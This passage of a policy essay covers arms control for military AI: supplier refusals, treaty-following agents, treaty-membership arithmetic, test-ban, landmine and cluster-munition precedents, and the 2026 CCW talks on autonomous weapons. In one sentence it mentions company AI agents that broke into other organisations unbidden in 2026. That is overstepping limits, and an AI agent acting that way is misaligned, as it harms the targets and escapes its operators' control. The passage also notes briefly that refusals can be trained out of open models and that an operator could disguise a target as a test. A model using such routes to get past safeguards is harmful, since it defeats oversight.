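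The government's supporters object to letting a company decide how armed forces may use software they depend on. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order in combat.

Anthropic's lawyer answered that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also argues that the appeals ruling exposes other firms to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

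The lawyer's answer is a reasonable objection to the designation, but it also shows why one supplier's refusal is a weak form of arms control. If the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, it can move the restricted use to another supplier. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months during the changeover, so officials apparently expected the refusal to delay them by months at most. A government could also run an openly released model without any supplier's consent.

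Restrictions by suppliers would work better if a treaty required them. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no AI would fire a weapon without a person's approval, and each wrote that condition into all its military contracts. A competitor could not then win business by offering looser terms, and a company that refused a forbidden use would be following its government's policy. Each country would still have to trust that the other's contracts, most of which would be secret, included the condition.

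### AI agents that obey treaties

Another proposal would build the restriction into the model. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes AI agents that follow their users' instructions except when an action would violate a designated treaty. States would agree on the treaty's text and configure the agents they deploy to refuse such actions. The paper argues that this could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring if states can overcome the remaining technical, legal and political obstacles.

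Treaty-following agents are an attractive remedy for leakage because copying the model would also copy the restriction. If an air force moved a treaty-following agent from its supply depots to a missile base, the agent should still refuse to send a launch order.

But the air force would control the agent and could retrain it to obey. Researchers have removed refusals from openly released models with a little extra training. Other countries would need to check which version was running, but inspectors have no reliable way to do that in a secret command centre. The air force could also use a simpler model. A program that classifies radar signals cannot interpret a treaty, and a language model that summarises intelligence reports may get no indication that the summary will reach a president.

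Treaty-following agents would be better suited to a ban on attacking infrastructure. *Treaty-Following AI* lists limits on infiltrating important networks among the agreements states might make. An agent ordered to break into a power company can usually tell that it is attacking infrastructure, although its operator could disguise the target as a test.

Restrictions built into agents would be most useful when the operator wants to comply. Nobody ordered the OpenAI and Anthropic agents to break into other organisations in the summer of 2026, so nobody would have had a reason to remove a restriction against it. But those agents belonged to companies, and the paper covers only agents that states deploy. To prevent similar accidents, governments would have to require the same restriction in agents that laboratories build and test.

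## What happens when only some states join

An agreement can also fall short because the states that matter most to its success never sign. Staying out is often attractive because an outsider benefits from the members' restraint without giving anything up. Some partial treaties have still achieved a good deal, depending on which states stayed out and how much the members had to give up.

### The arithmetic of joining

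Suppose ten states can build a certain weapon. Each gains 2 from every other state that gives it up, because it faces one fewer armed rival, and pays 5 to give it up itself. If the treaty has k members, the results are:

member's result = 2 × (k − 1) − 5

outsider's result = 2 × k

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 18 |
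| 10 | 13 | No outsiders |

If only three states signed, each would lose 1, so they wouldn't sign. If four signed, each would gain 1, but each would also be tempted to leave, because it would get 6 if the other three stayed in.

A clause that ends the treaty when membership falls below four removes this temptation. A state that left would end the treaty and get a payoff of 0 instead of 1. The threat is believable because the remaining three states would lose by continuing without the fourth.

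The clause gives a fifth state no reason to join, because the treaty survives either way and that state gets 8 by staying out and 3 by joining. The example settles at four members and six outsiders, although all ten would be better off if everyone joined. Each state would also rather be one of the six, so they may all wait for others to join first.

Members can give outsiders a reason to join by penalizing states that stay out. However many states have already joined, a state that joins ends up 5 worse off than if it had stayed out, so a penalty larger than 5 would make joining the better choice. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members. It also pays poorer countries to comply, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

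A minimum-membership clause deters withdrawal only by states that want the treaty to continue. The 1922 naval treaty between Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States had a version of this clause, under which withdrawal by any one of them ended the treaty for all five. Japan wanted a larger fleet than the treaty allowed, so the prospect of ending the treaty did not deter it. It gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

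### Two outsiders after 1963

France and China refused to join the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Both were still developing their first weapons, while the three original parties had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground. Joining would have hindered France and China more than the original parties, and China's government called the treaty a fraud.

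After the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963, France carried out more than 40 atmospheric tests and China more than 20. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union left the treaty in response. Each cared mainly about the other's weapons, and the French and Chinese tests were comparatively small, totaling roughly 30 megatons against more than 400 from all the atmospheric tests before the ban. The treaty could achieve most of its purpose without France and China because the largest polluters had joined.

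The people living near the test sites had less reason to be satisfied. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while the case was pending. France tested that summer anyway, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board. France moved its tests underground after 1974, and China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. Both outsiders eventually adopted the rule, but France took 11 years after the treaty and China took 17, and by then both could test underground.

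### A treaty that needs 44 particular states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Its negotiators tried to prevent another partial ban by naming 44 countries that must all ratify it before it takes effect. These were the countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Nearly 180 countries have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 are not among them, so it has not taken effect.

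| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

In the ten-state example, a rule that everyone must join works because each state has to choose between 13 and nothing, so none can benefit from staying out. But the example assumes that every state loses the same amount by giving up its weapon. If one of the ten lost 20, it would get 18 − 20 = −2 from a treaty of all ten, so it would refuse to join, and the other nine would each miss out on 13.

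India was roughly in that position. It wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons unless the existing nuclear powers agreed to a timetable for disarmament, and it objected to a treaty that could not take effect without India's ratification. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia said in 2023 that it was matching the American position. There are now nine holdouts, and each can cite the other eight as a reason not to ratify.

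The Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone avoided this problem by letting each country waive the treaty's entry-into-force conditions for itself. The test ban has no such waiver, but governments have put parts of it into practice. From 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion, and an international network of about 300 monitoring stations, built for the treaty, detected all six of its tests. But no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The restraint on testing also rests on national policies, which a government can change without formally withdrawing from a treaty.

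### Landmines and cluster munitions

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines chose to go ahead without the main military powers. Talks in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause needless suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately, had produced only restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. At the final talks in Oslo, two-thirds of the participants could outvote the rest. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, did not get it, and never joined. China, India, Pakistan and Russia have not joined either.

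In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). It took effect in 1999, after 40 countries had ratified it, none of which had to be a major power. Members may not have anti-personnel mines anywhere, so for them the treaty is a capability ban rather than a domain exclusion, but it is still the best evidence of how a treaty can affect states that don't join.

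More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Legal exports almost stopped. In 2014 the United States said that it was bringing its policy closer to the treaty and would not use the mines outside the Korean peninsula. Some of this might have happened without the treaty, because the United States had already banned exports in 1992. American restraint was also easy to reverse. One president dropped the 2014 policy, the next restored most of it, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

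A second group of states, led by Norway, used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. According to the mine-clearance charity MAG, the landmine treaty inspired their 2008 convention. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, after sales fell and some investors began to avoid such companies. But Russia and Ukraine, both outside the convention, have used cluster munitions against each other since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. The convention lets its members fight alongside countries that use these weapons, a concession to America's NATO allies.

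Governments began leaving both treaties in 2025. In March of that year, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munition convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty. Poland was the last of the five, and its withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026.

All five countries border Russia, which never joined and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. In the ten-state example, a member gains the same amount from each state's restraint. Finland gains almost nothing from Brazil's restraint but would gain a great deal from Russia's, which the treaty never provided. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) reports that it now plans to acquire a million new ones and warns of the danger to civilians.

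A minimum-membership clause would not have kept these five countries in, because about 160 others remain and no single departure could end the treaty. As a different safeguard, the treaty prevents a country at war from completing its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine has instead declared the treaty "suspended" for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

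Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020 and roughly double the lowest annual count, in 2013. The total also includes people hurt by other explosives left over from wars, so it is a poor measure of the treaty alone. Clearance continues, and teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

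### The talks on autonomous weapons

The most advanced negotiations on excluding AI from a military function are now taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Autonomous weapons find, select and attack targets without human intervention, and many governments want to ban some of them and restrict the rest. Requiring a person to authorise each attack would be a human-approval rule.

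The CCW sets out general principles and leaves the rules for particular weapons to separate protocols. It has five, including the ban on blinding lasers, and its parties adopted the most recent one in 2003. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one of the 128 parties can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 an expert group adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons after three years of work. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the report as defining these weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. All 128 parties could accept it partly because it bound none of them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

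Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair part of the November review conference suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

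The majority for a binding treaty is smaller than that vote suggests, because an "instrument" can also mean voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. The most detailed account of the last night is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published in a newsletter by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. The proposal became weaker at each stage.

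| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a draft protocol, to finish by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Russia argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

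The change of verb matters less than one might think from the argument over it. In 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee had been told to write a convention, and it could vote if consensus failed. States have not agreed on what the group on autonomous weapons should produce, and because the group works by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block it at every step.

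Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In a statement published as the conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

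### Consensus or a treaty among the willing

Consensus keeps the strongest military powers in the negotiations and makes them likely to accept the result. It also lets the state with the most to lose limit how strict the treaty is for everyone. In the ten-state example, the state that would lose 20 from restraint could hold the other nine to a text that required it to give up nothing.

Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urges frustrated governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Governments could hold their own conference, as they did for landmines, or use the General Assembly, which decides by vote.

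The UN General Assembly can approve a treaty that one country has blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India prevented the Geneva disarmament conference from adopting the comprehensive test ban, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. India could still prevent the treaty from taking effect, because it was one of the 44 states that all had to ratify it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid this second veto by taking effect after any 40 ratifications, as the landmine treaty did.

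A treaty on autonomous weapons might have less influence on states that don't join than the landmine treaty had. Mines were cheap, old and of limited use to the richest armed forces, whereas the United States and Russia expect autonomous weapons to be very useful. Campaigners against mines could also show photographs of people who had lost legs to them. Autonomous and piloted drones cause the same injuries, and investigators may be unable to tell which kind killed someone, which would make it hard to shame a government for using autonomous ones.

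Members could put some pressure on outsiders through trade. They could refuse to sell parts for autonomous weapons, or forbid their banks to finance such weapons. A company that wanted to sell drones to both members and outsiders might design them to require human approval. This pressure would work best if the members included countries that make parts outsiders cannot easily replace. It would have little effect on the United States or China, which can build most of what they need.

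The recent withdrawals also suggest that the countries most likely to leave such a treaty, or never to join, are those that expect to fight an army that has autonomous weapons. A treaty joined only by governments with no plans to build these weapons would be easy to agree on but would change little at first. It could still be useful later if it discouraged those governments from starting, which was also the best argument for the Seabed Treaty.

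### Who has to join each AI exclusion

The number of members an exclusion needs depends heavily on how much each one gives up. In the example, each member gains 2 from every other member. If keeping the promise meant giving up only 1, two states would be enough, because each would get 2 − 1 = 1. If it meant giving up 15, it would take nine states for each to benefit, since each would get 2 × 8 − 15 = 1.

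Two states, such as the United States and China or India and Pakistan, could gain from the weakest rule for nuclear command, a promise to each other that no AI will launch nuclear weapons. The strongest rule would remove AI from warning systems. A government that did this would want all nine nuclear-armed states to do the same, but none of them voted even for UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 on human control.

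A state that stays outside an agreement can be just as dangerous when the rule is easy to follow. If eight nuclear-armed states kept people in charge of their launches and North Korea did not, a software error there could still start a nuclear war. Negotiators might therefore want all nine in the agreement, but if they required all nine to ratify it before it took effect, North Korea could block it, as it can block the nuclear test ban treaty. They could instead let the agreement take effect between any two nuclear-armed states and leave it open to the rest.

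| Exclusion | Who has to join | What one outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI launch of nuclear weapons | Two rivals to begin with, nine for full coverage | Start a war through a software error |
| Human approval for attacks in orbit | The United States, China and Russia | Disable satellites that other countries depend on |
| No unsupervised AI on a shared power grid | The countries connected to that grid | Spread a blackout to its neighbours |
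| No AI attacks on foreign infrastructure | Almost every state | Carry out attacks or shelter those who do |

Three countries currently matter most in orbit. A rule on missile interceptors would be pointless without the United States, which has the main public programme to build them. With only three members, each would know that its departure could end the agreement, much as in the example with four. India, which shot down one of its own satellites from the ground in 2019, might be the next to matter. A rule about approaching other countries' satellites would need more members, because companies in Japan and Europe are also learning to inspect and repair satellites. Their governments could bind these companies through launch licences.

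For infrastructure, the number of states that must join depends on the rule. A limit on unsupervised AI in a power grid needs only the countries that share the grid, though they may not all belong to the same political bloc. The grid of continental Europe, for example, includes Türkiye and Ukraine, which are not bound by EU law. Members could penalize a country that refused the rule by ending their power trade with it, if losing that trade would hurt the country more than complying.

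A ban on using AI to attack infrastructure abroad needs by far the most members. An attacker in almost any country can run an AI agent on computers rented in another country and strike a water company in a third. Even if 190 governments obeyed the ban, one that did not could attack all the others or give criminals a safe place to work. Wide membership would still help, because each government that joined would have to investigate attacks launched from its territory, and attackers would have fewer countries to operate from.
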